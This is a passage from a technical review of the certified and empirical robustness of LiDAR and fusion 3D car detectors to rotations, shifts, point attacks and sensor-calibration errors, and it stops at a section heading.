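Let x be the camera image, p the point cloud and g(x, p) the detector's confidence in the car. COMMIT adds noise with standard deviation σx to every pixel value and separate noise with standard deviation σp to every point coordinate. h_q(x, p) is the q-quantile of the confidence over the noisy copies, so q = 0.5 gives the median. Separate standard deviations make sense because pixel values and coordinates have different units and scales, but in the experiments Huang and colleagues set both to 0.25 for rotations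 and 0.5 for shifts.

Now let z be the car's angle or distance, and let T(z) be the image and point cloud with the car in that position. COMMIT picks a grid of settings α₁, α₂, … across the range and runs the noisy detector only at those. The theorem states that for every z in the range, on the grid or not,

h_q(T(z)) ≥ the smallest h_q′(T(αᵢ)) over the grid,

where q′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − √(Mx²/σx² + Mp²/σp²)).

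Mx measures how well the grid covers the images. It is the largest distance, over every z in the range, between the image for z and the closest image on the grid. Mp is the same measure for point clouds. Dividing Mx by σx and Mp by σp expresses both distances in units of noise, and the square root combines them as in Pythagoras' theorem. For SECOND, only the LiDAR term remains.

Suppose both ratios are 0.5. The square root is then √(0.25 + 0.25) ≈ 0.71. Since Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, q′ = Φ(−0.71) ≈ 0.24. The median confidence at any angle is therefore at least the 24th percentile at the worst grid angle. If that percentile is 0.84, the car's median confidence stays above the 0.8 threshold over the whole range. If it is 0.7, the 0.8 threshold can't be certified, even if the median is 0.9 at every angle on the grid.

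The method needs a fine grid because the distances combine over all the points. Take 1,000 points on a car, each 2 m from the axis of the turn:

| Turn | Each point moves | Combined distance | Divided by σp = 0.25 | Percentile for the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 degrees | 3.5 mm | 0.11 m | 0.44 | 33rd |
| 10 degrees | 0.35 m | 11 m | 44 | practically zero |

A single step of 10 degrees would require a percentile too low to estimate with any feasible number of noisy copies. Huang and colleagues therefore split the 60 degrees from −30 to 30 into 600 intervals of 0.1 degrees, and the five metres of distance into 500 intervals of 1 cm. They ran 1,000 noisy copies for each interval.

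An even finer grid would probably help little. In 15 scenarios, the smaller ranges were also split into 600 intervals, which made the intervals for rotations within 10 degrees a third as wide. The certified results were almost identical. The spread of the detector's outputs under noise seems to matter more than the width of the intervals.

### From bounds on the box to a bound on IoU

For the second certificate, COMMIT applies the same theorem to each of the seven numbers of the box, from below and from above. This gives an interval for the centre, size and yaw. It then combines the least possible overlap with the real car and the largest possible union:

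IoU ≥ I_small / (V + V_large − I_large).

V is the volume of the real car's box, and V_large is the volume of the largest box that the intervals allow. I_small and I_large are lower limits on how much the smallest and largest allowed boxes overlap the real one, wherever they lie within the intervals.

These overlap limits are cautious. To find them, COMMIT draws one outline around every allowed position of the box and subtracts all of the outline that lies outside the real car. Take a car 4.5 m by 1.8 m, and suppose the intervals fix everything except the centre, which may be off by up to 20 cm lengthwise and 20 cm sideways. The outline measures 4.9 m by 2.2 m, or 10.78 m², and 2.68 m² of it lies outside the car's 8.1 m². The guaranteed overlap is 8.1 − 2.68 = 5.42 m², and the bound is

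IoU ≥ 5.42 / (8.1 + 8.1 − 5.42) ≈ 0.50.

The true worst case is an IoU of 0.74, because a real box cannot stick out on all four sides at once. To pass at 0.5, the intervals must therefore determine the centre to about 20 cm, even if the size, height and yaw are exactly right. This helps explain why every detector's certified rate under rotation falls to zero at an IoU threshold of about 0.6.

### The certified results

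The tables show the percentage of the 62 scenarios in which COMMIT proves that the smoothed detector passes throughout the range. The first table covers rotations of the car ahead.

| Detector | Det@80 within 10° | 20° | 30° | AP@50 within 10° | 20° | 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| CLOCs | 88.71 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 100 | 69.35 | 53.23 |
| FocalsConv | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
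| MVX-Net | 100 | 100 | 99.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MonoCon | 75.81 | 75.81 | 75.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second covers changes of distance.

| Detector | Det@80 at 10–11 m | 10–13 m | 10–15 m | AP@50 at 10–11 m | 10–13 m | 10–15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CLOCs | 67.74 | 64.52 | 61.29 | 79.03 | 48.39 | 48.39 |
| FocalsConv | 54.84 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MVX-Net | 100 | 98.39 | 85.48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
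| MonoCon | 64.52 | 51.61 | 27.42 | 41.94 | 0 | 0 |

A certified rate of zero means that the proof failed, but the detector may still have worked. Huang and colleagues also searched for the worst angle for each smoothed detector, and in that search MVX-Net kept an IoU above 0.5 in every scenario, even though its certified rate is zero. For CLOCs within 30 degrees, the rate was 98.39 per cent in the search, but only 53.23 per cent could be certified. The bounds on confidence are much tighter. For CLOCs over the same range, the search and the certificate both give 50 per cent. Huang and colleagues call their certification "pretty tight in many cases", which is fair for confidence but not for IoU.

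The paper summarises the rotation results as certified confident detection in all scenarios and a certified IoU in 53.23 per cent, but the first figure is for FocalsConv and the second is for CLOCs. CLOCs is the only detector with certificates of both kinds under rotation. Within 30 degrees, it is certified for confidence in 31 of the 62 scenarios and for IoU in 33, so it is certified for both in at least 2 and at most 31.

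The certificates support the claimed advantage of fusion detectors for CLOCs under shifts and the widest rotations, but not in general. For rotations within 20 degrees, COMMIT certifies SECOND's boxes in 100 per cent of scenarios and CLOCs' boxes in 69.35 per cent. SECOND fails the detection test only because the threshold is 0.8. At a threshold of 0.5, COMMIT certifies SECOND's detections in all 62 scenarios over the same range, and CLOCs' detections in 67.74 per cent. FocalsConv and MVX-Net, which also use a camera, have no certified boxes at an IoU of 0.5.

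SECOND's good result is in doubt. Another table in the appendix covers 15 of the same scenarios and gives SECOND a certified IoU rate of 0 per cent, even within 10 degrees and at an IoU threshold of only 0.3. If COMMIT had certified all 62 scenarios, it would have certified those 15, so the two tables cannot both be right unless their settings differed in a way the paper does not mention.

MVX-Net's figures have a similar problem. Its certified Det@80 within 30 degrees is 99.71 per cent, but the search found that the same smoothed detector passes in only 93.55 per cent of scenarios. The certified rate is a lower bound, so it cannot be higher than the searched rate. Nor can 99.71 per cent be a whole number of the 62 scenarios. The row also matches an appendix table for noise of 0.5, although Huang and colleagues state that they used 0.25 for rotations. The table for 0.25 has an even larger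 contradiction, with a certified rate of 50 per cent and a searched rate of 3.23 per cent. MVX-Net's certificates are therefore unusable until someone recomputes them.

### What smoothing does to the detectors

The certificates apply to the smoothed detectors and give no guarantee for SECOND or CLOCs as people normally run them. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, describes how the method likewise turns a classifier into a smoothed version and then certifies the smoothed version.

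Smoothing made CLOCs worse for moderate turns and better for large ones. For turns within 20 degrees, the ordinary version stayed above a confidence of 0.8 in every scenario, while the smoothed version did so in only half. For turns within 30 degrees, the ordinary version did so in 3.23 per cent of scenarios and the smoothed version in 50 per cent.

Part of this difference may come from training. If the coordinates are in metres, noise of 0.25 scatters every LiDAR point by about 25 cm in each direction, which is five voxel widths in the OpenPCDet version of SECOND. A detector not trained on such data would do badly, so Huang and colleagues trained theirs on noisy inputs. For photographs, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that an ImageNet classifier under standard smoothing was right 56.5 per cent of the time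 when trained with noise and 0.4 per cent when trained without it.

The best amount of noise depends on the detector. When Huang and colleagues doubled the noise for rotations to 0.5, the certified Det@80 of CLOCs within 30 degrees rose from 50 to 79.03 per cent. But SECOND's certified rate within 20 degrees, at a confidence threshold of 0.5, fell from 100 to 22.58 per cent, and it had no certified boxes left. This may be because CLOCs can still use its camera when noise blurs the car's shape in the point cloud, although the camera image is noisy too. A ranking of detectors at a single noise level therefore partly reflects how well that level suits each one.

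*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes a related open issue for classifiers, where smoothing can shrink the region of inputs that belongs to a class.

### How far can one trust the guarantee?

The proof relies on what Huang and colleagues call the fine partition assumption. COMMIT needs a limit on how much the sensor data can change within an interval of 0.1 degrees, but it measures only the difference between the data at the two ends. The assumption is that the data at any two settings inside the interval differ by no more than the data at the ends.

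They concede that this is hard to prove and support it with a test on camera images from six places in the simulated town. Their plots show no violation. But the widest rotation interval tested was 0.06 degrees, which is narrower than the 0.1 degrees used in the certificates. The shift intervals tested were more than wide enough, at 7 cm compared with the 1 cm used in the certificates. They report no such test for point clouds.

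Point clouds are harder to certify because the simulator scans the scene again for each angle. As the car turns, a beam that just caught its edge can miss it and hit a wall 10 m behind, so that point moves 10 m even though the car's corner has moved only 4 mm. With 1,000 noisy copies per interval and the allowance for error described below, COMMIT cannot estimate a percentile below about the first. This limits the combined movement of all points to about 0.6 m at a noise level of 0.25, so one such jump could rule out a certificate for the entire range.

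Matching the points of the two scans in a different order could reduce the distance, which is legitimate if the detector ignores point order. This does not help if the beam misses the car and hits nothing, because the second scan then has one point fewer and the theorem defines no distance between clouds with different numbers of points. Huang and colleagues do not explain how they matched the points or dealt with missing ones. Since they obtained many certificates, they probably measured Mp in a way that avoids these jumps, for example by comparing only the car's own points. It is unclear whether the theorem then covers the scans the detector actually receives. This is the most serious gap in the argument, and publishing the calculation of Mp would do much to close it.

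The 95 per cent figure applies to each scenario separately, so about three of the 62 confidence results could be wrong even if everything else is in order. To reach 95 per cent for a whole range, COMMIT divides the permitted 5 per cent risk equally among the 600 intervals, a standard step called the Bonferroni correction. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) explains this correction and shows that some earlier work on smoothed classifiers divided the risk incorrectly.

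COMMIT may have a similar flaw in its IoU certificates. Each interval needs 14 bounds, a lower and an upper bound for each of the box's seven numbers, but the published procedure divides the risk only by the number of intervals. In the worst case, the chance that at least one bound is wrong could reach 14 × 5 = 70 per cent. The real figure is probably far lower, because errors in the 14 bounds tend to occur together and many would not change the result. Dividing the risk by 14 as well would remove the doubt with little drawback.

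Even a flawless certificate would apply only to the scene for which COMMIT computed it, and would not carry over to the next street.

### Cost, and cheaper methods

For rotations, 600 intervals with 1,000 noisy copies each require 600,000 runs per scenario, a hundred times as many as the search for the worst angle. SECOND processes 20 sweeps a second, so this takes more than eight hours per scenario on one processor, or about three weeks for all 62 scenarios.

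The theorem also covers several movements at once, but the grid then grows very quickly. Certifying every combination of angle and distance would take 600 × 500 intervals and 300 million runs, or almost six months for a single scenario at the same speed. Adding sideways movement would make the calculation impractical without a better method.

Huang and colleagues point out that certification normally happens before a vehicle goes on the road. The smoothed detector, however, has to run on the road, and they estimate that it needs about 100 noisy copies for each prediction. SECOND would take five seconds to process these one after another, while a new sweep arrives every tenth of a second. A vehicle could process the copies in parallel, but this would require much more computing hardware. The certificate also applies to the exact median, and the median of 100 copies can easily fall anywhere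 between the true 40th and 60th percentiles. A confidence that is only just certified could therefore drop below the threshold in practice.

Newer methods might reduce this computation, although they were designed for classifiers. Lin and colleagues replace most of the noisy runs with a calculation. They run the network once, estimate how noise would spread through it by treating it as locally linear, and draw samples from a simple distribution over the classes. On ImageNet, this cut the time per image from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices, it cut the time for one classifier of tiny images from 91.8 to 2.8 seconds.

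A similar reduction would bring SECOND's eight hours down to about 45 minutes, but the method may not suit this detector. Noise of 25 cm moves most points across several voxel borders, so a linear approximation of SECOND is likely to be poor. The method also samples from an approximation of the noisy classifier, so the strength of its guarantee, unlike that of standard smoothing, depends on how good the approximation is.

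Delattre and colleagues tighten the statistics instead. They merge unlikely classes into groups, so the allowed risk of error is split among fewer estimates. COMMIT would gain little from this, because it corrects for 600 intervals, not for classes. Even dropping the correction entirely would change little. To be safe about the true 24th percentile, COMMIT has to use roughly the 19th percentile of its 1,000 samples, and without the correction it could use the 22nd.

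*Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (2025) describes FreqCert, which splits a shape into 32 smaller clouds of 128 points each. On ModelNet40, it gave higher certified accuracy than randomized smoothing at every level tested. As in the original form of smoothing, its guarantee holds only up to a limit on the combined movement of all points, so a rotation of several degrees would still require a grid like COMMIT's. Detectors would probably gain more from a tighter bound on IoU and a definition of distance that works for two different scans of the same car.

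## How do voxel, pillar and point-based detectors compare in other tests?

No family of LiDAR-only detectors is clearly the most robust to small rotations and shifts. When researchers rotated recorded cars by up to 10 degrees, voxel, pillar and point-based detectors all lost between 4 and 7 per cent of their AP on KITTI. Attacks that move individual points produce far larger differences between detectors, but PointPillars did worst in one such study and best in another. None of these tests searches for the most damaging rigid transformation.

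### Turned and displaced objects in recorded data

Dong, Kang and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, took the validation data of KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo and added 27 kinds of corruption, from snow to sensor noise, at five severities each. Three of them imitate movement:

| Corruption | What changes | Severities 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
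| Rotation | Each object's points turn about the vertical axis by a random angle | 0–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 and 9–10 degrees, either way |
| Moving object | The first third of the object stays, the second moves forward by c/2 and the last by c | c = 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 (presumably metres) |
| Motion compensation | The vehicle's recorded pose gains random errors | 0.02 to 0.10 in the rotation matrix, 0.002 to 0.010 in the translation |

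Only the first is a rigid transformation of an object. The second stretches the object, as happens when a car moves quickly during a sweep. The third disturbs the correction for the vehicle's own movement, and KITTI lacks the position data needed to simulate it.

The table gives AP for moderately difficult cars on KITTI at an IoU of 0.7, averaged over the five severities. Part-A2 is a two-stage voxel detector, 3DSSD is a fast point-based one, and PV-RCNN uses both voxels and points.

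| Detector | Works on | Original data | Rotation | Moving object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | voxels | 81.59 | 76.84 | 52.69 |
| Part-A2 | voxels | 82.45 | 77.50 | 54.62 |
| PointPillars | pillars | 78.41 | 72.70 | 50.15 |
| PointRCNN | points | 80.57 | 75.57 | 50.54 |
| 3DSSD | points | 80.03 | 76.98 | 52.47 |
| PV-RCNN | both | 84.39 | 79.93 | 54.60 |

Rotation lowered the detectors' scores by between 3.1 points (3DSSD) and 5.7 points (PointPillars). The two point-based detectors are toward opposite ends of this narrow range, so whether a detector is voxel, pillar or point-based explains little of the difference. Scores fell more on harder cars, with SECOND losing 3.1 points on easy cars and 5.3 on hard ones.

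These losses are small partly because the test is mild. The average turn is only 5.4 degrees, and even after a 10-degree turn, a box with the original heading would still pass the 0.7 IoU threshold if it were otherwise correct. AP would therefore fall only if boxes were already inaccurate or the turn caused other errors. The rotated clouds also resemble SECOND's training data, which included cars turned by much larger angles.

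The results are also averages at fixed severities, with a random angle for each object, so SECOND's AP of 76.84 does not measure its worst-case robustness.

The moving-object test lowered scores much more, by 28 to 30 points for all six detectors. SECOND's AP for pedestrians fell from 51.14 to 3.57, and PointPillars, PointRCNN and PV-RCNN all ended between 3 and 5. Because such different designs failed to the same extent, the geometry of the test is a likely cause. A displacement of 0.6 m is most of the length of a pedestrian's box. If the labelled box stays in place while most of the points leave it, a detector that follows the points will fail.

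On nuScenes, the standard measure is AP averaged over ten categories, with boxes matched by the distance between their centres:

| Detector | Original data | Rotation | Moving object | Motion compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 27.69 | 27.80 | 19.38 | 3.85 |
| CenterPoint | 59.28 | 54.68 | 44.30 | 11.02 |

Errors in motion compensation were by far the most harmful, but they were also large. An error of 0.10 in one entry of the rotation matrix can move a point that is 40 m away by 4 m. The trajectory attack on PointRCNN in an earlier section allowed errors of only 0.01. No detector can place a car correctly if its points are off by 4 m, so much of this loss has little to do with the detectors' design.

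The rotation results are more informative. PointPillars lost no AP, while CenterPoint, which Dong and colleagues class as voxel-based, lost 4.6 points. The gap is wider on the nuScenes detection score, which also counts errors in estimates such as size and orientation. CenterPoint fell from 67.33 to 58.19 and PointPillars only from 46.86 to 46.78. AP makes up half of this score, so it explains 2.3 of CenterPoint's 9.1 lost points. The rotation itself can't explain all of the other 6.8, because ignoring an average rotation of 5.4 degrees would lower the score by less than one point. Rotating the LiDAR points must also have worsened other estimates, perhaps of the objects' speed.

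PointPillars lost slightly more than SECOND on KITTI, so the apparent advantage for pillars doesn't hold there. On Waymo, Dong and colleagues tested only one LiDAR-only detector, PointPillars, and rotation lowered its score from 59.13 to 54.89. The two detectors in the nuScenes comparison also differ in more than cell type, since PointPillars uses anchors and CenterPoint doesn't.

Across all corruptions, Dong and colleagues found no clear difference between voxel and point-based detectors. On average, SECOND lost 13.7 per cent of its AP, PV-RCNN 14.0, PointPillars 16.5 and 3DSSD 24.3. They give 13.6 per cent for PointRCNN, but the AP values in their table imply 15.9.

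### Do other corruption tests agree?

In an earlier benchmark, *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors*, Li, Wang and colleagues applied 25 corruptions at six severities to 7,481 KITTI scenes, producing 1.12 million altered point clouds. Some corruptions rotated or shifted individual objects and were meant to represent cars with different headings and positions. Accuracy fell by 11 per cent on average across eight detectors. Detectors that use voxels, alone or together with points, withstood most corruptions better than purely point-based ones, and one-stage detectors generally did better than two-stage ones.

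Dong and colleagues note that their own results differ from these. The disagreement is weak evidence about rigid movement, because rotation and translation are only two of the 25 corruptions. The overall ranking also includes rain, fog, noise and missing points, so a detector could rank first overall but last under rotation. Like the later benchmark, the test uses fixed severities and does not search for the worst angle.

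Very small shifts can matter too. *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024) simulates the normal inaccuracy of a LiDAR, which is a few centimetres. One test moves selected points of an obstacle by 2 cm in the same direction (forward, backward, left, right, up or down), which would be a rigid shift if it selected all the points. Other tests move points at random, either anywhere in the cloud or only on obstacles.

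Random movements of less than 2 cm changed the number of obstacles detected by up to 17.5 per cent, and larger or more targeted changes altered it by up to 23.5 per cent. The experiments covered four well-known detectors and the one in Baidu's Apollo, a commercial driving system. A sideways shift of 2 cm keeps a car's IoU above 0.97, but moves about 40 per cent of the points into another voxel if the voxels are 5 cm wide. This regrouping might explain some of the changes in the number of obstacles detected. However, such changes can include extra false alarms as well as missed cars, and both percentages are maxima over several kinds of disturbance, so they do not isolate the effect of a shift in one direction.

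### Pedestrians at different angles and distances

A simulator can scan an object again after moving it, which avoids the main weakness of edited recordings. In *ObjVanish*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with pedestrians in CARLA, using a simulated sensor like KITTI's. They changed the pedestrian's shape, how strongly the body reflected the laser, and what the person carried, then varied the viewing angle, distance and speed of the ego vehicle. A detection counted if its IoU exceeded 0.5.

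The six detectors found ordinary pedestrians 76 to 96 per cent of the time in three scenes. When the pedestrian carried objects such as boxes or umbrellas, the detection rate fell to between 10 and 38 per cent. Distance strongly affected how well the objects hid the pedestrian, while viewing angle and vehicle speed had little effect.

The result for viewing angle does not apply to cars. A standing person is roughly as wide as they are deep, so turning them changes their outline much less than turning a car. Dong and colleagues found that rotation hardly affected pedestrian detection, with SECOND's AP falling from 51.14 to 50.83. The angle and distance tests in *ObjVanish* used people carrying objects chosen to hide them, so they measure how well those objects hid people rather than how well detectors find an ordinary pedestrian.

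The same study found one large difference between families, which came from altering the structure of the pedestrian model rather than from a rigid change. The alteration reduced detection to 48–52 per cent for PointRCNN and 16–26 per cent for IA-SSD, another point-based detector, while the four detectors that use voxels stayed between 76 and 90 per cent. The voxel detectors lost this advantage when people carried objects, and PointRCNN had the highest detection rate of all six in all three scenes.

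Li and colleagues then repeated the attack at a test site with a real 128-beam LiDAR on a stationary vehicle. For PointRCNN, the disguise worked 84.6 per cent of the time when the person walked towards the vehicle and 77.5 per cent when they crossed in front of it. The success rate was lower for crossing pedestrians with all six detectors, by 3.5 to 12.4 percentage points. Crossing changes both the person's position and the visible side of their body, so the drop can't be attributed to a shift or a turn alone.

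### Attacks that move individual points

Most comparisons of voxel, pillar and point-based detectors use non-rigid attacks, which can move each point in a different direction. These comparisons give only indirect evidence of how the detectors respond when a whole car rotates or shifts.

*A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (Zhang, Hou and Yuan, 2022) compared eight detectors on KITTI and Waymo. Its strongest attack uses a detector's gradients to move every point by at most 10 cm in total over 40 steps. Another attack removes the 2 per cent of points that matter most, and another adds 164 points near sensitive places. The table shows what percentage of its original accuracy each detector kept on KITTI, averaged over cars, pedestrians and cyclists.

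| Detector | Works on | Points moved | Points removed | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxel-RCNN | voxels | 80.2 | 64.8 | 91.5 |
| Part-A2 | voxels | 75.1 | 64.5 | 92.6 |
| SECOND | voxels | 70.8 | 67.9 | 85.5 |
| PDV | voxels | 61.6 | 48.1 | 64.1 |
| PV-RCNN | both | 49.8 | 63.2 | 90.6 |
| 3DSSD | points | 19.1 | 57.8 | 68.3 |
| PointRCNN | points | 14.4 | 68.5 | 72.9 |
| PointPillars | pillars | 7.3 | 65.1 | 89.8 |

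Zhang and colleagues' attack works poorly on voxel detectors, so they do not conclude that voxels protect against moved points, even though the first column seems to show this. In the version of SECOND they used, the input for each voxel is the average position of its points. All points in a voxel therefore have the same gradient, and the attack moves them in the same direction. Many then land in a different voxel, where the calculated movement no longer has the intended effect. In its ordinary form, with movements of up to 7 cm, the attack raised SECOND's accuracy by 3 per cent, and it became harmful only after they reversed its direction.

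Another experiment in the same study confirms that the attack understates SECOND's weakness. SECOND kept 49.8 per cent of its accuracy on point clouds designed to fool PointRCNN, but 70.8 per cent on clouds designed to fool SECOND itself. A worst-case attack on SECOND would do at least as much damage as one designed for another detector.

The poor result for PointPillars comes mostly from two of its inputs rather than from its use of pillars. The detector describes each point by its coordinates and reflectivity, its offset from the average position of the points in its pillar, and its offset from the pillar's centre. When Zhang and colleagues left out both offsets, the detector kept 64 per cent of its accuracy instead of 7. Changing the width of the pillars between 8 and 20 cm did not help.

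Chandorkar and colleagues reached almost the opposite ranking in July 2026. They compared two voxel detectors, CenterPoint and the newer FocalFormer3D, with two pillar detectors, PointPillars and the newer PillarNeSt. FocalFormer3D uses a transformer to find objects that are easy to miss, and PillarNeSt uses an image network adapted to point clouds. The table shows the percentage of car AP that each detector lost on nuScenes.

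| Detector | Works on | Points moved | Points added | Points removed | Internal features disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | voxels | 65.5 | 3.9 | 15.1 | 16.6 |
| FocalFormer3D | voxels | 38.9 | 7.8 | 20.6 | 17.5 |
| PillarNeSt | pillars | 20.2 | 32.2 | 24.6 | 8.0 |
| PointPillars | pillars | 10.0 | 85.4 | 25.9 | 8.6 |

A fifth attack, which used only the detectors' outputs, had almost no effect on car detection. For pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists combined, moving points reduced the voxel detectors' AP by more than 80 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for PillarNeSt and 24 per cent for PointPillars.

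Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that voxel detectors are more susceptible than pillar detectors to structured changes of coordinates. They suggest that voxel detectors memorise fine details of typical shapes, while a pillar merges everything in a vertical column and so hides small changes. The numbers fit this for attacks that move points, but they cover only four detectors. The choice of attacks also favours the conclusion, because Chandorkar and colleagues chose the attack that moves points for its strength against voxel detectors. They did so as part of an effort to be fair to every design by including at least one attack suited to each detector.

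PillarNeSt does not support their claim that working without anchors also makes detectors less robust. It finds objects the same way as CenterPoint, without anchors, but lost less than a third as much AP when points moved.

For objects that the detectors still found on nuScenes, the attacks affected yaw more than position or size. After an attack that removed points, FocalFormer3D made relatively few wrong detections, but many of its boxes pointed in badly wrong directions. AP by centre distance does not measure these errors. A detector that misjudges a car's yaw when a few points change may also do worse on cars with unusual headings, although the study did not turn any cars.

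Newer detectors were not consistently more robust than older ones. When an attack moved points, FocalFormer3D lost less AP than CenterPoint, but its confidence in cars fell by 59 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for CenterPoint. PillarNeSt lost twice as much AP as PointPillars under the same attack, but much less when the attack added points. Chandorkar and colleagues reasonably consider recent models as vulnerable as their predecessors. For attacks that moved points or disturbed internal features, cars within 20 m of the scanner were about as vulnerable as those 35 to 50 m away.

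PointPillars was the least robust of eight detectors to moved points in one study and the most robust of four in the other. The studies used different datasets, attacks and sets of detectors, so it is unclear which difference caused the reversal.

A third study removes the gradients altogether. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari (2025), in *Hi-ALPS*, argue that a successful attack may reveal either a weak detector or an unusually strong attack. They therefore used simple rules and made them gradually more harmful, altering a quarter or half of each object's points:

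- Level 1 moves random points in random directions, by up to about 5 cm for a car.
- Level 2 moves random points towards the object's centre.
- Level 3 moves the outermost points towards the centre, which damages the outline.
- Level 4 adds or removes random points.
- Level 5 adds or removes points at the outline.

Level 1 had little effect on any of the six detectors: SECOND, PointPillars, PointRCNN, PV-RCNN, Part-A2 and VoxSeT, a voxel-based transformer. With half the points altered, they kept around 75 per cent of their accuracy at level 2 and less than 50 per cent at level 5. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari found no clear link between a detector's family and its robustness, though PointRCNN and PV-RCNN tended to do best from level 2 onwards. PointRCNN was among the weakest detectors in the gradient attack by Zhang and colleagues, so its rank also depends on how the points move.

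### Do these rankings predict robustness to rigid movement?

A detector proved safe against an attacker who can move every point by up to 10 cm would also be safe against shifting a car's recorded points by 10 cm or turning them by up to about 2.4 degrees. The shift moves each point by 10 cm, and a 2.4-degree turn moves even the corners of a typical car by only about 10 cm.

A detector that fails under the point attack may still withstand rigid movements, because it may fail only when neighbouring points move in different directions, which never happens in a rigid movement. A detector that is completely safe against the point attack could still fail after a 10-degree turn, which moves the corners by 42 cm, far beyond the attacker's limit. A failed attack also does not prove that a detector is safe, because a better attack might succeed, as the results for SECOND show.

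PointPillars illustrates why the rankings may differ. One of the inputs that made it vulnerable is each point's offset from the average position of the points in its pillar. If a car shifts and its points stay in the same pillars, the average moves with them and this offset does not change, but an attack on individual points can change it. The other offset, from the pillar's centre, changes in both cases.

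Six detectors appear in both the rotation test by Dong and colleagues and the point attack by Zhang and colleagues, so we can compare the two rankings. Both tests used KITTI, but the first column below covers only cars, while the second covers all three kinds of object.

| Detector | Accuracy kept when objects turn by up to 10 degrees | Accuracy kept when an attack moves points by up to 10 cm |
|---|---|---|
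| 3DSSD | 96.2% | 19.1% |
| PV-RCNN | 94.7% | 49.8% |
| SECOND | 94.2% | 70.8% |
| Part-A2 | 94.0% | 75.1% |
| PointRCNN | 93.8% | 14.4% |
| PointPillars | 92.7% | 7.3% |

PointRCNN and PointPillars rank in the bottom two in both columns, but 3DSSD is first in one and fourth in the other. The rank correlation is 0.43, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation. Two random orders of six detectors would agree at least this well about one time in five. The values in the first column also span less than 4 percentage points, so small differences in training could change their order. At best, this is weak evidence of a connection, and it applies to average rotations, not the worst ones.

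The search by Huang and colleagues remains the main evidence on worst-case rotations and shifts of a car, and SECOND was the only LiDAR-only detector they included. None of the studies here includes such a search on pillar detectors, point-based detectors, hybrids like PV-RCNN, or detectors without anchors like CenterPoint. The closest test of a point-based detector is the trajectory attack on PointRCNN, but it moved different parts of a sweep by different amounts. SECOND's low confidence on turned cars could therefore be typical of LiDAR-only detectors or specific to its design.

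## Does adding a camera help when the two sensors disagree about position?

A camera can still help when its calibration is slightly wrong, but published results differ on how much error a fusion detector can tolerate. On nuScenes, most fusion detectors still beat a LiDAR-only detector when the calibration is off by up to 3 degrees. On KITTI, errors of a few degrees or less cut the AP of several fusion detectors by half or more, which would put them far below LiDAR alone.

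The two sensors disagree when the recorded position of one relative to the other is wrong, even though nothing in the scene has moved. Huang and colleagues simulated a different problem, in which the car ahead moved and both sensors detected it in the same new place. Vibration, heat and strain on the mountings cause errors in the recorded position. *MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which the calibration of deployed systems drifted by 0.5 to 2 degrees over time. Dong and colleagues mention that the team behind the ONCE driving dataset had to recalibrate its sensors almost every day.

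### What one degree does to CLOCs

CLOCs pairs 3D and 2D candidates by how much they overlap in the image, so a calibration error acts directly on its main evidence. Take a camera with a focal length of f pixels. A yaw error of θ moves a projected box near the image centre sideways by about f × tan θ, and a car of width w at distance d spans f × w / d. With a focal length of about 721 pixels, as in KITTI, and a car 1.8 m wide at 30 m:

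- the box moves by 721 × tan 1° ≈ 12.6 pixels
- the car spans 721 × 1.8 / 30 ≈ 43.3 pixels
- the IoU falls from 1 to (43.3 − 12.6) / (43.3 + 12.6) ≈ 0.55

The same calculation for other errors and distances gives:

| Yaw error | IoU at 10 m | IoU at 30 m | IoU at 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 degrees | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 1 degree | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 2 degrees | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

A pitch error is similarly harmful, because a car is about as tall as it is wide. A roll error (a rotation about the camera's line of sight) hardly moves a car near the centre of the image. Unlike a rotation, a sideways shift causes a displacement in pixels that shrinks with distance at the same rate as the car's size in the image, so a 10 cm error leaves an IoU of about 0.89 at any range.

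CLOCs never moves a box, so a calibration error can only change the boxes' scores. If a distant car's projected rectangle no longer overlaps the camera's detection of that car, the car looks like a false alarm, and CLOCs may rank it lower than SECOND alone would. At 50 m, a 2-degree error shifts the rectangle almost completely off its own car and close to the edge of one in the next lane.

How much a camera can help also depends on the LiDAR detector. Pang and colleagues gained 5.90 points of AP by adding a camera detector to SECOND, but only 0.39 by adding the same one to the stronger PV-RCNN. When the gain is that small, even a small calibration error could make the combined system less accurate than LiDAR alone.

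### Detectors that look up image features

MVX-Net and FocalsConv use the calibration earlier than CLOCs does, to decide which image features belong to each LiDAR point or voxel. In the example at 30 m, an error of 12.6 pixels is 29 per cent of the car's width, so about that share of the points on the car's back would receive features from the background. Points on the road or a wall beside the car would receive features from the car. These features affect the box as well as its score, so the error can move or resize the box, which cannot happen in CLOCs.

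Some newer detectors need a less exact match between the two sensors. FUTR3D and TransFusion start from candidate objects and use a transformer to gather image features for each one. BEVFusion converts both sensors' features into top-down maps and combines the maps. Narayanan and colleagues use a map with 0.5 m cells, in which a yaw error of one degree moves the image features of a car at 30 m by about one cell. Later convolutions can partly compensate for this shift.

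### CLOCs under a wrong calibration

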